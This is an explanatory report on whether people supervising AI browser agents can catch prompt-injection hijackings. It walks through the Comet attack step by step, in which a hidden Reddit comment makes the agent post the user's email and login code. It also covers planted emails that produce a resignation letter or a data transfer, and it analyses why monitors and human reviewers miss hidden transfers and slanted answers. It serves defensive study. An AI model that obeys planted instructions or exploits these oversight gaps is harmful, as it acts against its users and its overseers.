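# Human oversight of AI browsers as a defence against prompt injection

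## How a browsing agent is hijacked and where a person can step in

An AI browser is a web browser, or a browser extension, with a built-in browsing agent. The agent is a language-model system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's task. It can book a flight or sort an inbox, working inside the user's own accounts. Because it reads text that other people wrote, it is exposed to prompt injection, in which a third party plants text in a page, an email or a shared document and the agent follows it as if it were the user's instruction. The result is an out-of-line action, which is anything the agent does that the user's request did not call for or would not have allowed. Developers defend against this with better models and filters, and they also count on people to notice what the agent is doing and stop it.

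AI browsers change quickly. Perplexity, a search company, launched Comet in July 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas for macOS on 21 October 2025, with an "agent mode" in preview for paying users. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 July 2026 as the date of the announcement that Atlas would be withdrawn and 9 August as its last day, and *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that it is gone. The browsing agent is still available in the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Android Authority reported that ChatGPT's "Work mode" was also getting a cloud browser, which can run without appearing on the user's screen. Comet, Dia and Opera's browser compete with these products, and Google and Microsoft have added their own assistants to Chrome and Edge. Findings about Atlas therefore describe a product that no longer receives updates. They may not apply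 to its successors, so each one has to be checked separately.

### The loop, and the missing boundary

A run is one execution of a task, from the user's request to the final answer, and it proceeds as a loop. The browser's software assembles an input for the model: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the content of the current page (its text, buttons and form fields, often with a screenshot) and the actions so far. The model returns one action, such as clicking a link or typing into a form. The browser carries it out, the page changes, and the software adds the new page to the input and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns an answer for the user instead of another action. A run can take many steps. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, built for the company's own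 testing, that could steer an agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps.

A browsing agent's model repeatedly takes in text written by strangers alongside the user's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dated 8 December 2025, explains the weakness this creates by comparing it with an older one. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a form field and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance so that the database can never interpret the field's contents as part of it. Language models have no equivalent protection. A model receives the user's request and a stranger's comment in one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of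 words) and predicts the next token from everything before it. Nothing in this mechanism forces the model to treat the request as an instruction and the comment as data.

Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training models to give the user's instructions priority, marking page content as data, and running detectors over incoming text. David C objects that all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. OpenAI reports that early injections were blunt commands, but the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the manipulation fraudsters use on people. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 example that looks like a routine email about a restructuring, with action items and a mention of a compliance system. The company says filters do not usually catch fully developed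 attacks of this type because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. A person reading that email might not find it odd either.

A hijacked agent can do great harm because it acts with the user's permissions. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that a less privileged party manipulates into acting for it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. For a browsing agent, those tools include any site the user has logged in to.

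### Statements that the problem may be permanent

David C concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" as SQL injection can be, and that language models may be a poor choice for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Two weeks later, on 22 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expected that finding and patching attacks faster would keep reducing the risk. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that outside experts called the risks "a feature not a bug".

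David C bases his claim on how current models work, so it would not apply to a model with an enforced boundary between instructions and data. OpenAI bases its claim on experience with adversaries who keep adapting. The Decoder called OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading, and David C's account gives some reason to agree. A scam exploits a person's lapse of judgement, whereas an injection exploits the model's lack of the boundary between instructions and data that other software has.

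OpenAI and the NCSC have kept to the same view in later guidance. By March 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on systems that limit the damage "even if some attacks succeed". It also expected that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a human employee, but cautioned that using one is not always feasible or worth the cost. In May 2026 the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand put their names to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), in which the agencies write that input controls, including injection filters, can "partially mitigate" many common risks. In interim advice on agents in general, dated 20 August 2026, the NCSC warned organisations not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model or the agent framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls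 for Agentic AI Systems*. If some injections will always get through, something outside the model has to catch or contain them, and a person is one option.

### A request for a summary that ended in the user's inbox

In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a demonstration of an attack on Comet. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a user who opens a Reddit thread and clicks the button to summarize the page. One comment contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until the reader clicks on it. The left column below follows their account. The right column is a reconstruction based on the pages the agent visited, and it assumes the user had the agent's tab in view.

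| What happened | What was there to see |
|---|---|
| 1. The user opens the Reddit thread. | An ordinary discussion, with the text of one comment covered |
| 2. The user clicks the summary button. | The assistant starting work |
| 3. The agent reads the page, covered text included. | The same Reddit page |
| 4. The agent opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address. | An account page in place of Reddit |
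| 5. The agent goes to a Perplexity login page and requests a one-time code for that address. | A login form for a service that already has the user logged in |
| 6. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the code. | The user's own inbox and the message with the code |
| 7. The agent replies to the Reddit comment with the address and the code. | A new reply in the thread containing both |
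| 8. The attacker reads the reply and can take over the Perplexity account. | Nothing new |

After the click in step 2, the attack needed nothing more from the user. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another site's data, but that protection did not help because the agent moved between sites with the user's privileges.

A person watching the agent could easily catch this attack in time. Summarizing one page doesn't require opening another, so step 4 is already suspicious, and nothing reaches the attacker until step 7. But people ask for a summary so that they can spend less attention on a page, and they have little reason to watch the agent produce it.

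The demonstration shows only that one product could be hijacked in the summer of 2025. It gives no attack success rate (the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal) and did not test whether real users would have noticed. Brave also had a commercial interest in the result, although Perplexity acknowledged the flaw two days after the report of 25 July and began to fix it. The first fix was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the flaw had been fixed, but after publication on 20 August Brave found that the fix was still not complete. Brave later made several more disclosures, which Sahib cites in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* as proof that Comet was no exception.

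Other injections are much harder for an observer to notice. In a demonstration that OpenAI published in December 2025, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent reads a planted email in the inbox, sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation, and never writes the out-of-office reply. The task gives the agent good reason to open the mailbox and compose text, so only the wording and the recipient reveal the hijacking. Someone who glances at the screen occasionally would see an agent working on email, as requested.

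The restructuring email is even harder for a person to catch. In testing, the attack worked half the time against ChatGPT when the user had asked for deep research on the day's emails about a "new employee process". That request gives the agent a reason to look up an employee's details, but not to send them to an outside address. The planted text presents the transfer as a compliance step, so a person would have to know that the company has no such compliance system in order to object. A person is therefore much more likely to catch an attack when the attacker's goal is far from the user's task.

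### Four points at which a person can act

A person can step in before the run, during it, at a single step, or afterwards. At each point, the user, who gives the agent its task, has some ways to intervene, and the operator, the organisation that runs or deploys the agent, has others. The operator is OpenAI for a ChatGPT subscriber and may be the employer for office staff.

Before the run, the user decides what to ask and which accounts to leave logged in. OpenAI advises people to use logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's logins, whenever the task allows it, and otherwise to log in only to the sites the task needs. It also advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for planted text to influence the agent. If the product draws up a plan first, the user can read that too. Operators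 have stronger tools. They can give the agent only the sites, accounts and powers the task needs (least privilege) and enforce this with lists of permitted sites and short-lived credentials. In the Comet case, an agent without access to Gmail could not have read the code, whatever instructions the comment contained and whether or not anyone noticed them.

Least privilege can also block legitimate tasks, though. David C reports a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, an agent that had read strangers' comments on Reddit would have only a stranger's privileges, and the attack would fail at step 4. The agent would also fail at any legitimate task that combines the open web with the user's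 own accounts, and such tasks are much of the reason to have an AI browser.

Once the run has started, the user can watch the page, take over, or stop the agent. Some products have a watch mode, which requires the user to keep the page in view while the agent works on a sensitive site. When Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief pointed to its "Watch Mode", which Fortune (2025) reported was meant to keep users aware and in control on such sites. A watch mode would have interrupted an unattended Comet run at Gmail, provided that the list of sensitive sites included webmail. An operator can watch many runs at once and cut off an agent's network access. In August, the NCSC advised real-time monitoring of higher-risk activity, with named people responsible for the agents. Agents' speed makes monitoring harder for both users and operators, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors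 warn that agents can outpace human monitoring.

A confirmation prompt requires less stamina from the user, because the agent pauses and the user only has to allow or refuse one action. OpenAI designs its agents to ask before certain consequential actions, such as making a purchase or sending an email, and Chaikin and Sahib want a prompt immediately before every email an agent sends. The developer or operator decides in advance which actions trigger a prompt, and the user can't see which ones they missed. A rule that covered only purchases and emails would not have triggered a prompt at any point in the Comet run, because the agent sent out the address and the code in a Reddit reply. OpenAI's Safe Url instead aims to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks whether to send it.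 Safe Url is an automated monitor, a program that inspects pages or proposed actions and blocks them or alerts a person. Its prompt is also more informative, because it shows the user the data that would leave as well as the action.

After the run, the user has the final answer and any traces left in their accounts, such as a sent message, a reply under a Reddit comment or a missing out-of-office note. The user can still undo some damage, for example by changing a password, but cannot recall a resignation letter that the chief executive has read. The run record, which stores the sequence of pages, actions, screenshots and stated reasons, is a fuller source, but the operator can see more of it than the user. OpenAI, for example, does not disclose its agent's full reasoning traces to outside users. David C recommends that operators log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including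 the model's full input and output and every use of a tool, partly because attackers have to refine their attempts and the early failures may appear in the log.

Even when an agent's actions are logged, a hijacking can be hard to find. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors describe agents' logs as very large and often repetitive or loosely structured, which makes it hard to extract what matters. They also give the example of a procurement agent that an attacker exploits to change contracts and approve payments. Its audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action under its own identity. A reviewer therefore has to compare what the agent did with what somebody asked it to do.

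## What an overseer can detect in theory

When an overseer compares an agent's actions with the user's request, some deviations are easy to spot and others are nearly impossible. The difficulty depends mostly on what the overseer can see of the action and what they already know.

### Four kinds of out-of-line behaviour

A foreign action is one that has no place in the task. When the Comet agent opened Gmail while summarizing a Reddit thread, anyone who knew the user's request had enough information to object. But agents also make harmless detours, such as searching for a page that has moved, so an unexpected page doesn't prove that the agent has been hijacked. A user who stopped the agent at every detour would get little work done with it.

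A wrong detail is harder to spot because the action itself belongs to the task. The agent might pay the right invoice but send the money to the wrong account, or order the right book but have it delivered to the wrong address. The resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration is close to this kind of error. A person can recognise a wrong detail only by knowing the right one. Most users have some idea what a flight should cost, but few know a supplier's account number, and an employee of the operator watching the same run probably knows neither. Agents also get details wrong when no attacker is involved. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists calls to real tools with incorrect parameters among the errors that look plausible and are difficult to verify.

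A hidden transfer sends data out inside a step that looks ordinary, such as a search or a form submission. The restructuring email attempted such a transfer. To object, a person has to know what information the step sends, which the screen may not show, and that the destination should not receive it.

A prompt injection can slant an agent's answer without causing any unusual action. Suppose a user asks which of three hotels is best, and text planted on one hotel's page leads the agent to recommend that hotel. The agent opens the three hotel pages and writes a recommendation, as it would have done without the planted text. To notice the slant, the user would have to know the answer already or read the three pages.

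An overseer can't fully rely on the agent's own explanation. Mitchell and colleagues cite findings that an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures. Even an accurate explanation can mislead. In the restructuring case, it would have mentioned a compliance step, which sounds like a good reason.

### The chance of a catch

A person catches an out-of-line action only if four things happen. A sign of it appears, the person is looking (or the agent asks), the person recognises the sign, and the person acts before the harm occurs. The chance of a catch is therefore a product:

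$$P(\text{catch}) = P(\text{sign}) \times P(\text{looking or asked}) \times P(\text{recognises}) \times P(\text{acts in time})$$

Each factor is the chance of that event given that the earlier ones happened. The numbers below are invented for a user who looks at the agent's tab about a third of the time but nearly always reads the final answer.

| Kind of behaviour | Sign appears | Looking | Recognises it | Acts in time | Chance of a catch |
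|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign action | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 16% |
| Wrong detail | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Hidden transfer | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Slanted answer | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2% |

Only experiments with people supervising agents can supply real values, but whatever the values are, the chance of detection is a product of probabilities and can't exceed the smallest of them. If this user watched the whole run, the chance of catching a foreign action would rise from 16% to 53%. The chance of catching a hidden transfer would rise only from 1% to 3%, because the transfer gives the user almost nothing to see.

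A confirmation prompt makes the user more likely to look, because the agent asks, and gives them time to act, because it waits. Suppose the prompt displays the detail in question, the user looks at it 95% of the time, and they are certain to be able to act in time. The chance of catching a wrong detail then rises from 5% to 34%. But if the user has approved so many harmless prompts that their chance of recognising the detail as wrong drops from 0.4 to 0.05, the chance of catching it falls to about 4%, no better than with occasional glances and no prompt.

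Some attacks give the user several chances to notice them. The Comet agent opened three out-of-place pages before it posted the reply. If a user had an independent 16% chance of catching the attack at each page, the overall chance would be 41%. The chances aren't independent, because a user who has stepped away misses all three pages. The true figure is therefore between 16% and 41%, and probably nearer 16% for anyone who started the agent in order to do something else.

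*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, describes the same conditions more generally. It reports on a 2025 seminar at which researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law tried to define effective oversight. In their account, it requires epistemic access (being able to find out what matters about the situation), causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access corresponds roughly to there being a sign and the overseer recognising it, and causal power to acting in time. Self-control and intentions mostly concern whether the overseer is looking. That can be difficult for a browsing agent's user because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, the same person has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions, judge whether those actions are safe and foresee their consequences.

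### Rare attacks and false alarms

An overseer has to catch hijackings under way while leaving harmless runs alone, and almost all runs are harmless. The rate of hijacking in ordinary use is uncertain, so this example assumes one run in 10,000. It also assumes that the overseer, either a person or an automated monitor, detects 90% of hijacked runs and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones.

In 10,000 runs, the overseer flags 0.9 hijacked runs on average and raises about 100 false alarms on the 9,999 runs that were not hijacked. Under 1% of its flags are real, so someone investigating them will check more than a hundred, on average, for each hijacking they find.

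Better detection hardly raises the share of flags that are real. Even at 100% detection it is only about 1%, because harmless runs produce nearly all the flags. For half the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 harmless runs. The share depends much more on how often runs are hijacked than on the detection rate. If one run in 100 is hijacked, as might happen on a site that attackers have filled with planted text, the same overseer raises 189 flags in 10,000 runs, and 48% of them are real.

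Limiting false alarms to 1% of harmless runs also requires a much lower rate per action when the overseer judges actions one at a time. If errors are independent, an overseer who wrongly objects to 1% of harmless actions will interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-action runs. To interrupt only 1% of those runs, the overseer could object to no more than about one action in 5,000.

Security analysts who monitor computer networks already work under these conditions. According to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, they sift through many alerts, most of them false positives, and have to investigate each one.

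### When to stop a run

Flags that are wrong 99% of the time can still be useful. Whether to act on one depends on how harmful it would be to act on a false flag compared with ignoring a correct one. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of decisions under uncertain evidence, gives a rule for making this choice.

Let p be the share of runs that are hijacked. The evidence ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence in a hijacked run divided by the probability of seeing it in a harmless one. Multiplying the prior odds, p/(1−p), by the evidence ratio gives the odds that the run in front of the overseer is hijacked. Stopping is worthwhile when those odds, times the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Rearranged, the rule is to stop when

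$$\text{evidence ratio} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

If p is one in 10,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9,999/1,000, or about 10. An overseer who follows the rule will stop a run once the chance that it has been hijacked reaches about one in 1,000.

In the previous example, a flag is 90 times as likely in a hijacked run as in a harmless one (90% against 1%), which is well above this threshold. The overseer should therefore stop every flagged run, even though more than 99% of them are harmless. Per 10,000 runs, the false alarms cause about 100 units of harm, while catching hijackings prevents 900. If a miss is only 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold rises to about 200 and the overseer should ignore the same flags. Stopping flagged runs breaks even when a miss is about 111 times as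 harmful. The ratio is probably well above that for an agent with access to a bank account, and probably below it for one that compares recipes without any logins.

The four kinds of behaviour differ in the evidence ratios they can produce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all hijacked summaries open the user's inbox and that one harmless summary in 1,000 does. Opening the inbox then has a ratio of 500, so seeing it once is enough evidence to stop the task. The pages and clicks behind a slanted answer look the same whether or not the browser was hijacked, so their ratio is close to 1. No threshold helps there, because an overseer who stopped tasks on that evidence would stop the harmless ones too.

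*Vigilance and Target Detection* separates two reasons for missing a signal that correspond to this difference. An observer may have low sensitivity (d′), meaning they are poor at telling signals from everything else, or a strict response criterion, meaning they respond only when the evidence is strong. Better displays can improve sensitivity. The criterion depends on what the observer expects and on the consequences of being right or wrong.

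Real users are unlikely to find the right criterion on their own. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, objected to applying signal detection theory to long watches because the theory requires observers to know the exact probability of a signal, which participants in typical experiments had little chance to learn. The objection is stronger for an AI browser. A user who has never seen a hijacking may put the chance of one at one in a million, which would raise the threshold in the example from 10 to 1,000 and lead the user to let all 101 flagged runs continue.

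### Long watches and rare targets

Psychologists have studied long watches and rare targets separately, and the two lines of research apply to different points in a run. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that vigilance experiments use signals that come and go, whereas people who screen medical images or luggage look at each picture for as long as they like. Watching a live agent is closer to a vigilance task, because a suspicious page may disappear within seconds. A confirmation prompt or a run record stays until the reader moves on, so checking one is more like screening.

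Vigilance research began in 1943, when the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing submarines. He published his main experiments in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes how participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, and reported the rare occasions when it skipped a step. Some watched for two hours without a break. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

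That is a modest loss, and most later work agrees that it comes early. Teichner compared 37 studies and concluded that, for signals that don't require the eye to follow movement, the loss is small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. He also complained that none of the studies met his original standards, mostly because participants had too little practice and researchers hadn't measured how well people detected the signal to begin with. A decline of this kind therefore matters little for a user who watches an agent for five minutes, unless the task is demanding, in which case it can begin within minutes. Speed makes a task more demanding, so an agent that clicks quickly is harder to watch. People miss more signals when more harmless events go by per minute, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that this holds even when the proportion of signals stays the same.

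A break after the first half hour completely restored the performance of Mackworth's participants, and a telephone call one hour into the watch, urging them to try harder, sharply improved it. Warning them in advance about a supposed danger zone, where they should be on high alert, had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, add that feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. An AI browser that only reminds users to stay alert therefore relies on the least supported of these measures.

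Researchers still disagree about what declines. Some early experiments found a loss of sensitivity, and others found only a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate take seriously the simpler explanation that people stop attending to the display for a while. Watch mode would miss such a lapse, because it can check that the page is in view but not that the user is thinking about it.

The second line of research concerns the rarity of targets. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The task did not require people to catch a fleeting signal, so the result is as relevant to prompts and run records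 as it is to live watching.

People miss much rarer targets even more often. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, as reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Even 0.15% is 15 times the rate of hijackings assumed above, and any particular form of hijacking would be rarer still. The 27% is not a forecast for foreign actions, because an inbox that opens in the middle of a summary may be far more conspicuous than a small object in a crowded suitcase. The figure is more worrying for wrong details, which a person has to pick out from a screen full of correct ones.

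People can also miss more rare targets the longer they watch. In *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, participants who monitored for occasional targets missed 40% of them in the first block of trials, which lasted under two minutes, and up to 76% by the end. With frequent targets, the miss rate settled at about 17%. Each block with occasional targets contained only two, so the miss rate for any single block is rough.

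Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists and airport screeners, and describes it as stubborn. Planting harmless test cases would show overseers more of what they are looking for, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of them, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more rare targets, and it also raised false alarms.

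The increase in false alarms suggests that the remedy worked partly by making people more willing to report a target. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity typically lowers both correct detections and false alarms, which suggests a stricter criterion and a shorter search. Up to a point, both changes follow from the stopping rule. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 1% raises the threshold from 1 to 99. People go wrong when they adjust to the rarity of attacks without giving enough weight to the harm of missing one.

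### When asking more often reduces safety

If a miss is harmful enough, the stopping rule seems to favour asking the user about almost everything. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that this can backfire, because every question uses up some of the attention the user will need for a later, dangerous action.

In Turan's model, a program called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far:

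$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. A dangerous action can get through because the guard doesn't flag it for review or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the guard's threshold reduces missed flags but increases mistaken approvals.

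Turan ran this model on 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software. The last two columns give the share of dangerous actions that got through.

| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to review | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

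No human reviewers took part. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows from it. He credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to earlier researchers and calls for a study to fit the curve to real people. He supplied the reference labels himself. Three reviewers simulated by language models, with different attitudes to risk, agreed only moderately on which actions were risky (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If real people differ as much, "recognises it" in the product formula has no single correct value, because whether an action is out of line depends partly on what a particular user would have allowed.

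Turan acknowledges that it is too optimistic to assume a fresh reviewer never errs. The assumption that a reviewer never recovers is too pessimistic, since Mackworth's participants were back to normal after half an hour's rest. The set of actions is also unusual because Turan classed 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking, whereas a browsing agent's user may approve hundreds of harmless actions and never encounter a dangerous one.

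When attacks are rare, asking a reviewer about fewer actions is still safer, but only if the guard that selects them includes the dangerous ones often enough. Suppose a run of 100 actions contains one dangerous action, equally likely to fall anywhere. On Turan's curve with C = 25, a reviewer who sees all 100 catches it about 56% of the time. If the guard sends only the 20 actions it scores as riskiest, the reviewer stays fresh and catches the dangerous action whenever it is among them. Asking less is then clearly safer if the guard includes that action 80% of the time, but if it does so only 40% of the time, asking about everything is safer despite the reviewer's fatigue.

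The case for asking fewer questions depends on how well the guard ranks actions, and a guard will rank foreign actions more easily than hidden transfers. An unnecessary question takes a few seconds of the user's time and may also make their next answer less reliable, an effect the stopping rule ignores when it treats the harm from a false alarm as fixed. Experiments and records of everyday use could show how quickly answers become less reliable with real confirmation prompts.

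## Experiments on people supervising an agent as it works

No published experiment appears to have hijacked a real browsing agent while people watched it. Any estimate of what people would catch therefore has to come from related research. The three closest studies cover compromised assistants, deceptive websites, and different ways of supervising an agent on the live web.

### Three hundred people with compromised agents

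For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants. Each person used a language-model agent to complete three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or replying to email. The researchers had arranged for the agent to go wrong in every task. Participants did not know that the study was about security. They received a role and a goal, and a tutorial encouraged them to concentrate on getting the work done.

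Some of the agents gave slanted answers. The recruitment agent favoured a candidate whose CV contained planted text, and the travel agent added $10 to one company's fare so that a rival looked cheaper. Others got a detail wrong, such as the agent that inflated a patient's score on a depression questionnaire. The email agent sent personal information to an attacker, then deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply. Li and colleagues class five of the nine cases as prompt injections, and the email attack also began with a planted message. In another case, which involved no attacker, an agent that had booked a medical appointment copied information about the user's heart surgery into a flight booking.

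The experiment compared three levels of warning. One group saw a static notice at the start, and another saw a small reminder beside every response. The third group saw an alert dialog that appeared when the agent's output was suspicious and halted the work until the participant acknowledged it. A questionnaire then asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in what the agent produced. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

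| Warning | Group size in the method | Group size in the results | Noticed something odd | The same rate as a count of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static notice | 101 | 183 | 8.6% | 47 of 549 |
| Persistent reminder | 103 | 60 | 20.0% | 36 of 180 |
| Interrupting alert | 99 | 60 | 25.0% | 45 of 180 |

The two sets of group sizes contradict each other. The percentages fit only the second set, and only as shares of tasks (the counts in the last column are reconstructed on that basis). Li and colleagues write that 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, but this figure is the chance of noticing one in any one task. Elsewhere they report that 85 of 303 people (28%) noticed an attack.

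The discrepancy also weakens the comparison between warnings. Li and colleagues say that random assignment produced balanced groups, but the groups had 183, 60 and 60 people. If people were not assigned at random, the warnings may not explain the whole difference in results between the groups.

People identified the attack far less often than they noticed something wrong. They identified it in 2.7% of tasks with the static notice and 17.2% with the alert. That is about a third and two thirds, respectively, of the tasks in which they had noticed something, so the alert seems to have helped people understand the problem as well as notice it.

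Li and colleagues rank the alert above the reminder, but the difference in noticing is nine tasks out of 180, which could easily be chance. There is better evidence that either one works better than a notice at the start. Only 24% of people in the static group confirmed seeing that notice.

### Where the alert helped

The alert made a large difference in some tasks and little in others.

| Task | What the agent did | Noticed with static notice | Noticed with alert |
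|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letters | Put a German spelling of "University" in an English letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Web search | Stopped searching and made up its citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Email | Sent out personal information and deleted the messages | 9.3% | 15% |
| Travel | Added $10 to one company's fare | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the effort that checking takes. Someone who has just seen an alert can reread a letter or check a citation, but checking a fare means getting a price from somewhere else. The email task has a simpler explanation. The agent had deleted the evidence, so looking harder after an alert wouldn't have revealed it.

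These percentages are rough because very few people did each task. If the 60 people in the alert group were divided evenly, about 20 did each task, so 15% is three people and 50% is ten. The alert's apparent benefit in the email task is about one extra person. The contrast between the two easier tasks and the two harder ones is still large enough to take seriously.

The alert condition also assumes that suspicious output has already been detected, which an automated monitor would have to do in a real product. The experiment therefore tested what people do after a monitor has correctly raised the alarm, and in three quarters of the tasks they still reported nothing odd.

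A real monitor would also raise false alarms, more than a hundred for every true alarm at the rates assumed earlier. Participants in this experiment did only three tasks each, too few to get used to dismissing the dialog, so 25% may be optimistic for an alert that people see every day.

Warnings could even reassure people. Participants who missed the attack often said that they trusted agents more afterwards, and the increase tended to be larger among those who had seen reminders or alerts. One said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". In the alert group, people who missed the attack found the experience more pleasant than those who noticed it (4.59 against 3.96 out of 5). A user who dismisses a correct alert may therefore trust the agent more after it has failed.

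### Who noticed

Technical professionals noticed slightly less often than other participants at every level of warning. With the static notice, 6.8% of professionals and 9.6% of others noticed, and with the alert, 22.2% and 26.5% did. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts use their knowledge to judge the agent's output but trust the process that produced it.

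That explanation is plausible, but the data give it little support. If the percentages are converted back into counts and pooled across the three groups, professionals noticed attacks in 44 of 357 tasks (12%) and everyone else in 84 of 552 (15%). Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The gap looks larger in the coding tasks, where no professional noticed a malicious software package that 8.1% of other participants noticed, but those rates fit 0 of 22 people and 3 of 37. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave people no visible protection. Participants with a master's degree or doctorate also noticed attacks less often than those with less education (4.6% of tasks against 10.7%), and that difference is harder to attribute to chance.

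Before the tasks, about three quarters of participants said they felt sure they could spot problems with AI, but they noticed at nearly the same rate as unconfident participants (8.0% versus 8.9%). How often people said they double-checked an AI's output made no difference either.

People who put little trust in the agent's output during the task noticed a problem in 23% of tasks, compared with 7% for the rest. But they reported both their trust and what they had noticed in the same questionnaire after the task. Noticing a problem may therefore have caused the distrust, so this is weak evidence for training users to be suspicious.

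### How far the result carries over to AI browsers

The 8.6% could be too high or too low as an estimate for an AI browser. One reason it may be too high is that answers of "unsure" counted as noticing the attack, as did reports of oddities unrelated to it. Every task contained an attack, so the false alarm rate is unknown and cannot be subtracted. If 5% of people would have reported something odd about a harmless cover letter, most of the 6.3% who did so under the static notice would have been raising false alarms.

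The questionnaire may have raised the figure too. In the sample questionnaire for the cover-letter task, participants answer whether anything seemed odd and then, two questions later, read that one of the letters contained manipulated content. Anyone who read that before answering about another task had good reason to be suspicious.

On the other hand, participants were doing invented tasks for invented people, so they could not know, as a real user might, that the applicant never studied in Germany or that the ride normally costs $10 less. They also had nothing to lose, and people spending their own money may check more.

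The larger difficulty is that most of the tasks did not involve browsing. Participants exchanged messages with an agent and read what it produced, using documents and a simulated mailbox. Because they did not watch an agent move from page to page, the experiment provides little evidence about foreign actions, which are the easiest for a watcher to spot. Li and colleagues also asked only what participants had noticed, so the rates do not show whether anyone stopped the agent in time.

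Within those limits, the experiment gives a rough estimate of part of the formula for the chance that a supervisor catches a problem. Because an alert makes people look, the share of alerted people who notice the problem approximates the chance that a sign appears multiplied by the chance that they recognise it. That product was about a quarter for these nine failures and about 15% for the email attack.

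### Overseeing an agent on deceptive websites

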